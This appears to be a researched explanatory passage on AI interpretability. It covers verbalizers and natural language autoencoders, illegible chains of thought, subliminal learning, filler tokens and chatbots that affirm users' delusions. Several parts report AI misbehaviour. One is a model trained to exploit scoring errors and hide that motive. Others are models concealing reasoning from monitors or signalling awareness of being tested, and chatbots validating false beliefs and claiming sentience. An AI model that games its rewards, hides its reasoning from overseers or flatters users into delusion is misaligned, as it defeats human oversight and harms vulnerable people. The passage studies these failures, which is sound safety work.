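The failures are less conclusive. An activation recorded while the target reads a name may not contain the person's favourite food, even if the target could produce it later. In the third row, the verbalizer also had to name foods it had never encountered. Li and colleagues studied only models with about 8 billion parameters, and larger verbalizers might do better.

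### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a way to train a verbalizer without questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer, V, receives an activation in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, R, reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training makes this quantity as small as possible, on average, over many activations h:

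‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the *fraction of variance explained*:

1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the description was no more useful than guessing the mean. A score of 0.7 means the error is 30% as large as the error from guessing the mean.

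An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense about activations, so training begins with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off in the middle and wrote what a model might be thinking about at that point. The researchers trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the guesses. This typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded descriptions that led to better reconstructions and penalized those that drifted too far from the style of the warm start. The score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

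Nothing in the reconstruction formula requires a description to be true. Let s be any reversible change to the text, such as swapping "cat" and "dog" throughout. If the verbalizer applies s to everything it writes, and the reconstructor undoes it before reading, then

R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The reconstruction is identical, even though every description of a cat now mentions a dog. This is the same problem as with *ka* and *mo*. Only the warm start and the penalty favour ordinary English.

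Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time. This is good evidence against a code that depends on particular words or their order. But a false description remains false when translated into French, so two models that consistently misdescribed things might also pass these tests.

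### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by intervention. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written anything, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break.

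When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might simply have made that word more likely wherever it could fit. Another experiment addressed this objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked the model for an odd number, while a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They then edited the description to turn the reward into a penalty and added the difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than before, and more often than after a random change, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers as the right answer. They took this as evidence that the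 description had captured a belief about the reward. However, they also found that the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and they apparently could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public service.

Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker interpretation. The added numbers carry the content of the edit, so they may work like an extra line in the prompt saying that even numbers lose points. The model would then respond to this new information whether or not the original description was right.

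Both experiments test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. To separate the two, researchers could make the same edit in a description written by a person or in one from an unrelated poem. If "mouse" replaced "rabbit" just as often, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can turn English into useful changes, but not that the verbalizer had read the model's plan.

### False descriptions that reconstruct well

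Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledged that the verbalizer's descriptions contain many false claims. When the model was reading about Korean historical records, for example, the description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. In the system for Opus 4.6, the text supported about 64% of claims about its general theme, 28% of claims about people or things, and 24% of claims about details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim from a description also made the reconstruction worse than removing a false one did, but this difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

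They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). In four systems that Anthropic had released, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Even so, a different model could use the descriptions to choose the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

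An example from Lek and colleagues shows how a description can tell a reader what kind of sentence a model was processing and still badly mislead them about the details. The text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of a man really named Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was revealing somebody's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

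The figures from Lek and colleagues may overstate the problem for some purposes because they measure agreement with the text, not with the model's internal workings. The researchers classed a claim as unsupported if the text neither stated nor implied it, so a correct claim about the model's plans could count against the verbalizer.

In August 2026, researchers tested how much the warm start matters. They used the released code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and changed only the guesses Claude supplied. In one version, every guess ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, because it took up space and didn't help with the reconstruction. Praise of Carthage mixed into the guesses took a little longer to disappear.

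In another version, Claude wrote deliberately false statements about each text. A separate model later judged the verbalizer's claims against the texts:

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

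The verbalizer that began with false statements ended up reconstructing almost as well as the ordinary one, although more than 99% of its claims were still implausible. Training for reconstruction had hardly made it more truthful, and the ordinary verbalizer became less truthful as its reconstruction score improved.

The false descriptions still contained some information about the texts. Claude had almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up, and the verbalizer learned to do the same. That word matters a great deal, since a system trained on only the final paragraph of each guess, which concerned the last word, reached 0.67. Claude's false statements may also have followed patterns that depended on the texts. If it usually replaced recipes with stories about dogs, the reconstructor could learn that "dogs" means a recipe. A person might not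 have noticed such patterns, because models can pass information through data that seems unrelated.

This was one small and fairly old model, trained on 20,000 documents instead of the usual 100,000. Even its ordinary verbalizer was much less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6, which had a lower reconstruction score of about 0.61. So the experiment gives no reliable estimate of how often a larger system is wrong, but one clear case is enough to show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions.

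### What a successful round trip proves

A successful round trip shows that the description contains information about the activation that this particular reconstructor can use. Šekrst and Geld distinguish this from explaining what the activation does. A library's shelf mark identifies a book to someone with the catalogue, but it doesn't describe what the book is about.

Matching a description to its activation may also require very little information. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a released reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B to match descriptions to activations from 40 conversations, and the matches were correct 95% of the time. Picking one conversation from 40 takes only about 5.3 bits, which the general topic could provide. A description several paragraphs long contains many more claims than this test can check.

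To test whether the reconstructor could detect a false claim, Denamganaï had another model change one claim in each description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". According to the reconstructor, the original version matched the true activation better than the altered one 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 35 conversations the difference could be due to chance. When the alternative was a description of a different conversation, the original matched better in all 320 comparisons. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the reconstruction depends on a piece of wording even though what that wording says is false.

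The 60.2% figure depends on Denamganaï's assumption that the verbalizer's original description was true. But Lek and colleagues found that about 93% of claims from Anthropic's released system for the same model were unsupported or contradicted. If many of the original claims were false, replacing one with another falsehood would leave the reconstructor little basis for favoring either. The result still shows that a high reconstruction score is weak evidence for any single claim, but it doesn't cleanly measure how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones.

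Researchers can also reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for claims that another model could verify from the text and a penalty for claims it could refute. This substantially improved accuracy when they used it for only the last 50 steps of training, but using it throughout made the descriptions vague, since vague claims are hard to refute. The method also can't directly correct claims about the model's plans or beliefs, because the text doesn't show whether they are true. Lek and colleagues instead had the reconstructor predict a range of possible activations, which slowed the growth of false claims but didn't directly reward accuracy.

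### Blind tests of verbalizers

The best evidence for verbalizers comes from experiments in which the target has information that the verbalizer lacks. Researchers have trained models to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the model trained on the secret word and gave the difference to a verbalizer. For most of the models, the verbalizer's description revealed the word. Li and colleagues had found that verbalizers did not recover what a target had learned about made-up people, so success seems to depend on the method and on what the target has learned.

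Bazzani and Mossing tested a different kind of hidden information. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every phrasing of the question, it did better with a verbalizer's descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The descriptions therefore conveyed something from the activations that the model couldn't report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger reader could find the clues there without a verbalizer.

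Scores on every test that Bazzani and Mossing used improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Later, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind mathematical answers. Stopping training at the best reconstruction score would therefore have produced a verbalizer that was less informative about both than an earlier version.

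Anthropic has also tested verbalizers in a more realistic investigation. It trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to hide this motive, then had an AI agent investigate. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the agent found the motive 12–15% of the time with a verbalizer and less than 3% of the time without one, in both cases without access to the data that had created the motive. The test was not fully blind, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation and may have learned about the motive from that model's settings instead of from the activations. That would matter mainly to an investigator who wants to know what the model was thinking about at a particular moment, rather than only what it has learned.

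A blind test is harder to arrange for a model's beliefs. According to Anthropic's summary, descriptions suggested Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested on 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these signs became less common or stayed the same when they rewrote test questions to look more realistic. These signs also rose and fell as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested.

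These results show that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld point out that the activations might be tracking the artificial style of the questions, while the verbalizer adds the idea that the model believes it is being tested. Researchers could check this by giving a model ordinary requests that look like benchmark questions but come with strong evidence that a real person needs the answers. If the model acted as though the requests were real but the descriptions still mentioned a test, the verbalizer would probably be responding to the style.

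## Language-model text that looks like noise or looks like sense

Gibberish in a language model's text may affect the model's answer, and a tidy explanation may have little to do with how the model reached that answer. The text may therefore be harder to interpret than it seems, even though, unlike the model's activations, it is already in words and needs no verbalizer.

### Illegible chains of thought

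Some models trained with reinforcement learning drift into strange language while reasoning before they answer. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues published extracts from the chain of thought of o3, an OpenAI model, including the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In other extracts, o3 apparently used "watchers" to mean the people overseeing it, so a reader could work out the meaning of at least some of its odd words by comparing examples.

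In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose tested 14 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Ten wrote a chain of thought before answering: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3, and six of Anthropic's Claude models. Another model rated how hard each chain was to read. All the reasoning models except Claude sometimes mixed in random words, nonsensical phrases and foreign characters, then returned to fluent English for the final answer. One chain about a chemistry problem began normally and later included "Mom likes y'all base abstracts". The gibberish was more common late in a chain and on harder questions. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, almost never wrote gibberish, so the reinforcement learning used to make R1 seemed the likely cause.

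Jose then tested whether QwQ was using the gibberish. He cut off each chain where it became illegible and made the model answer immediately from what was left. In his paper, he reports that this reduced accuracy by 53%, but elsewhere he described the result as a 36% increase in wrong answers. The figures can both be correct if accuracy fell by 53% of its original level, for example from about 40% to 19%. A fall from about 68% to 32% would also fit if the second figure means 36 percentage points.

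He also collected 100 answers from QwQ to each question to see whether the less legible attempts did better. Comparing attempts at the same question matters because harder questions produce both more gibberish and more mistakes. The average correlation between legibility and success was 0.061, close to zero.

Jose considered three explanations, which predict different results:

| Explanation | Accuracy without the gibberish | Success of gibberish compared with English |
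|---|---|---|
| An artefact of training, with no function | Unchanged | The same |
| A leftover habit that prompts the next step | Lower | The same |
| A hidden code that is better than English | Lower | Higher |

His results best fit the leftover-habit explanation. When the answer is right, reinforcement learning rewards the whole chain, including words that were there by chance, and later steps may come to depend on those words. Similarly, someone who learned a phone number by chanting it may need the rhythm to recall it, though the rhythm doesn't contain the digits. However, a hidden code that worked as well as English would produce the same results, so the near-zero correlation is evidence only against a code that works better than English.

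*The unintelligibility is ours* instead compares o3's wording to ordinary language drift, in which a way of writing slowly changes because nothing keeps it close to human style. A more efficient code probably wouldn't repeat "disclaim" twice in a row. *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought* suggests that nonsense might help a model escape a repetitive line of reasoning by pushing the old text further back.

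### Problems with the removal test

Cutting a chain at the first illegible passage also removes everything after it. Suppose a chain reads "6 × 17 is 102, marinade marinade, 102 + 9 is 111". If the experimenter cuts it at "marinade", the model loses the last step of the sum and may well get the answer wrong, even though "marinade" didn't contribute to the calculation. Jose repeated the test with smaller pieces of text and got similar results, but this didn't restore any useful later steps.

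A more precise test would delete only the nonsense words. This is difficult because the models Jose tried could not reliably tell which words mattered. The edited text would also be unlike anything the model normally writes, which could itself reduce accuracy. To control for this, researchers could train one copy of a model on the edited chains and another on the originals, then compare the two.

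In 2026, *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* exposed a more basic problem. R1 is free to download, and Jose had used a copy run by an outside company. A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code but a different company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, none of the chains was seriously hard to read, and the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 29%. Much of the gibberish evidently arose because the first company had set R1 up badly. Like the radio signal BLC1, the pattern was really in the data but did not come from the source Jose wanted to study.

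Jose accepted that this had contaminated his results and that his paper did not properly support some of its claims. He thought the QwQ results were less likely to be affected but was not confident. The rerun did not repeat the removal test. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, from April 2026, also describes difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using another model as the judge, which may, for example, penalise a sentence in good Chinese.

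This doesn't explain o3's strange vocabulary, since OpenAI ran that model itself, but it removes much of the evidence that reinforcement learning commonly makes models reason in gibberish.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

Text can also look like noise and still change a model that trains on it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) called this *subliminal learning*. They told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format, and trained another copy of the model on them. This training raised the rate at which the second copy named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12% to more than 60%. Numbers from a copy with no special preference had no such effect.

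The preference did not pass between models with different origins, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5. It did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which apparently began training from the same settings. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a general code for "owl", since any capable model should have been able to learn one.

Cloud and colleagues also proved, for a simplified case, that if two networks start with identical settings and one changes slightly, training the second to imitate the first's outputs on any subject will generally move the second in the same direction. A change that makes a model favour owls also slightly alters which numbers it picks. The easiest way for a model with the same starting settings to match those numbers is to make the same change, so it comes to favour owls too.

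The numbers therefore carry information about the first model's preference, much as chimney smoke carries information about a fire. They aren't a message, because the model did not choose them for what they would convey. A codebook wouldn't help a person read them, since the effect depends on billions of shared settings.

Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that much of the effect came from a few places where models with different favourite animals would have written different tokens. When they left these tokens out of training, most of the effect disappeared. Paraphrasing the prompts also usually stopped it.

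### Filler tokens

A model may also benefit from text unrelated to the question. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues reported that rows of dots could replace a chain of thought on some tasks, but only after special training. Some newer models need no such training. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models short problems and made them answer immediately, with either nothing or *filler tokens*, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, before the answer. The filler was the same for every problem, so it could not contain information about any particular answer.

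The gains reached 13 percentage points. These are some of the results with counting as the filler:

| Model | Task | Correct without filler | Correct with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic in several steps | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multiplying four-digit numbers | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Arithmetic in several steps | 51.0% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Arithmetic in several steps | 34.5% | 32.7% |
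| DeepSeek V3.2 | Multiplying four-digit numbers | 70.6% | 77.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on the arithmetic task. But the researchers could not insert the filler into its answers themselves, and they warned of selection effects, so the answers with and without filler may not be fully comparable.

Filler may help because a model does a full round of calculation for every token it processes, so extra tokens give it more computation to use on the problem. In a Qwen model that Baherwani and colleagues studied, filler made of animal names improved accuracy much more than filler made of Fibonacci numbers, and a probe could also recover the correct answer better from activations at the animal-name positions. But on one multiplication test, the benefit remained even when they prevented the filler positions from using the question, so extra work on the question could not have caused that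 gain. The filler may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention over the rest of the text.

These results make removal tests harder to interpret. If researchers removed "1, 2, 3" and accuracy fell, they would know that the model benefited from the filler, but not whether the filler contained information about the problem. Replacing the filler could also mislead them. When the filler was words such as the names of colours or fruits, another Qwen model's accuracy on multiplication fell from about 90% to nearly zero. The model had largely abandoned the required answer format and written long outputs, so its lower score was not evidence that it had lost useful reasoning.

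In experiments, models have also deliberately concealed reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so a readable chain of thought is no guarantee that nothing is hidden.

### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

Readable steps can be misleading even when nobody is hiding anything. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, where *trace* means a chain of thought. They used artificial school mathematics problems. In one, a salt marsh has a certain number of manatees, each manatee has a certain number of organs, and the model has to find the total number of organs. Numbers wrap around after 22, so 21 × 16 gives 14. A program can check every line because it has a record of which quantities each step requires.

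The researchers trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, giving some of them traces that belonged to different problems. Those models still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, although they never wrote a valid trace.

This does not show that a nonsensical trace can replace a real one, because models that wrote no trace at all scored 88%. Most of the problems were short enough to solve without written steps. On the longest familiar problems, the swapped traces did not help. Models with swapped traces scored 20%, compared with 25% for models with no trace and 99% for models trained on correct traces.

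Partly scrambled traces did help. In another version, Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the tokens in roughly the first 30% of each trace's sentences and left the rest intact. No trace was valid as a whole, yet the models got 75% of the longest familiar problems right. The readable sentences may account for most of the benefit, perhaps along with names and numbers that survived in the scrambled part.

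Even models trained only on correct traces were less reliable on harder problems. On problems with 23 operations, they answered 58% correctly, but 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid traces. In just over half of the invalid traces, every line was well formed and the arithmetic was correct, but a step used the wrong quantity or named something that wasn't in the problem.

Right answers from wrong steps are more likely in this test because there are only 23 possible values, so a wrong quantity sometimes has the same value as the right one, and because multiplying by zero removes the effect of earlier mistakes. The model may also have done useful reasoning internally even when its trace was invalid. The models were tiny by current standards, so the 31.6% is not an estimate for today's leading systems.

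Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) found stronger effects in an earlier study, *Beyond Semantics*. They trained models on formal planning problems and reported that training on traces unrelated to the problem worked about as well as training on correct ones. Models trained on either kind of trace did better than models trained on solutions alone, and those trained on unrelated traces generalised better to unfamiliar problems. The effect of an irrelevant trace therefore seems to depend on the task, and the 82% result does not confirm the earlier finding.

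Researchers disagree about what this implies for larger models. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on both studies, compared a chain of thought to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and dismissed some earlier critical results as a quirk of obsolete models. *State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position that fits much of the evidence. It argues that the text plays an important part in producing the answer and can sometimes be read as logical steps, but does not faithfully explain the computation.

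### The supposed vocabulary of DALL-E 2

An invented word can have a consistent effect on a model without belonging to a hidden language. In 2022, Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis studied DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that turned text into pictures. It was bad at drawing words, so when they asked for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, it drew gibberish. When they typed some of the gibberish back in, "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. Daras and Dimakis proposed that DALL-E 2 had a hidden vocabulary and that the farmers were talking about birds eating their crops.

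The researcher Benjamin Hilton soon disputed this. He found that adding ordinary words such as "cartoon" or "3D render" often made the phrases produce something else, even though a word for birds should still mean birds in a cartoon. He thought the successes were mostly luck, perhaps helped by the phrases' resemblance to Latin species names.

That resemblance is a plausible cause because DALL-E 2 broke unfamiliar words into pieces, and "Apo" and "plo" also occur in Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names for the swift and weaver families of birds. Raphaël Millière showed later that year that he could design such words. For example, he joined parts of the words for "cliff" in several European languages, and the result produced pictures of cliffs. Both the gibberish and Millière's inventions could work because they resembled real words, even if DALL-E 2 had no private vocabulary.

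Readers supplied the story about the farmers. DALL-E 2 produced a picture for any string of letters, so every piece of gibberish seemed to mean something. To test the proposed vocabulary, a researcher could have written down the meanings of 50 gibberish words, then asked people who didn't know those meanings to identify the subjects of new pictures generated from those words.

### Secret messages from chatbots

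A chatbot can make this kind of over-reading worse by agreeing with it. In June 2025, *The New York Times* described a woman who had asked ChatGPT to connect her to a higher plane, as a Ouija board is supposed to. ChatGPT told her that the beings she wanted had arrived, and she came to believe that one of them was her true partner. In August, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on a man who had killed his mother and himself. He had earlier asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese restaurant receipt for hidden messages, and it claimed to find references to his mother, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.

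People with psychosis found secret messages in newspapers and broadcasts long before chatbots existed. Unlike a newspaper or broadcast, a chatbot can answer someone who asks whether a message was meant for them, and it may say yes and add details. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues (2025) reviewed reported cases and argued that chatbots can reinforce delusions by mirroring and elaborating on what users say. Such cases can't establish how often chatbots cause delusions and how often they only encourage existing ones.

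Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models in scripted conversations in which a user became increasingly delusional. The models offered help or a safety warning in only about a third of the turns where one was appropriate. Jared Moore and colleagues (2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them, and found that the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages. Because the researchers chose people who reported harm, the figure is weak evidence about ordinary users.

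In one well-documented case, Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent about 300 hours in three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that together they had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether this was real, and its replies reassured him. The episode ended when he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which answered that it was almost certainly not real. Asking ChatGPT again had added little evidence because each answer depended on the same long conversation, including what he had said in it.

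Someone who thinks a chatbot has found a hidden message in a receipt can test this by giving it a stranger's receipt. If the chatbot finds an equally personal message there, its reading of the first receipt is worthless as evidence. The person should start a new chat for each receipt, turn off any memory of earlier chats, and not mention what they expect to find. A friend who doesn't know which receipt is which should judge the results.

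A similar test would work for the strings of symbols that some people post online, believing their chatbots use them to talk to other AIs. Adele Lopez (2025) described communities that exchange such strings. Several models could translate the same string separately, as the four scholars did with the Assyrian inscription. But models trained on similar writing may share associations, such as linking a spiral with growth or recursion. Agreement would be persuasive only if the translations conveyed something specific that the symbols didn't already suggest.

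### Five tests for a puzzling text

Researchers can test what a passage contributes to a model's answer by changing the passage or giving it to another model:

| Test | Informative result | What it suggests | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the passage | Accuracy falls | The passage helps the model | Useful steps disappeared with it, or the edited text is unfamiliar |
| Replace it with unrelated text | Accuracy stays the same | Its particular content isn't needed | The problem is easy enough to solve without it |
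| Paraphrase it | Accuracy falls | The exact wording matters | The paraphrase left out something useful |
| Resample, and compare many attempts at one question | Attempts with the strange text succeed more often | The strange text may be a better way to reason | The model writes it when it is already close to the answer |
| Hand it to another model | The other model does better with it | It contains information that others can use | It gives away the answer |

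Most of these tests are more useful in combination. If accuracy falls when the passage is removed but not when it is paraphrased, the model is probably using the passage's ordinary meaning. If accuracy also falls after careful paraphrasing, and other models can't use the original passage, a private code becomes more plausible. If the passage consists of filler tokens, removing them would lower accuracy, but replacing them with another suitable filler would not.

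Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of change, some harmless and some adversarial, at fixed points in models' own chains of thought. Using several kinds helps separate the effect of losing information from the effect of the interruption itself. For example, a paraphrase might delete "wait, let me check that", which contains no mathematics but may prompt the model to find a mistake.

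*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a chain of thought contribute to the answer in competition mathematics. A researcher can test this by stopping the chain at different points and having the model finish it many times from each one. If the model's success rate jumps from 20% to 80% after one sentence, that sentence probably contains an important step. If the rate was already 80% after the first line, most of the later text was unnecessary.

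A failure to help another model is harder to interpret. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models incomplete chains of thought from 12 reasoning models and measured how well the weaker models could finish the tasks. Across 85,000 chains, those from the best-performing and most efficient models were the least useful. These chains may skip steps that a weaker model needs, as an expert's notes in ordinary English may for a beginner, so they need not contain a secret code. The measure also helped predict whether weak models could check detailed mathematical or logical reasoning, but it was less informative for chains that relied on facts.

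Most of these tests would probably miss the number lists about owls. Another model that only read the lists would have no reason to mention owls, and only training a closely related model on them would reveal the effect.

Outside researchers also can't run all of these tests on the most capable models. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. In 2026, OpenAI released the reasoning behind a mathematical proof as a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Such a summary may explain the proof well, but it can't show whether the original text contained gibberish, or whether the model needed it.
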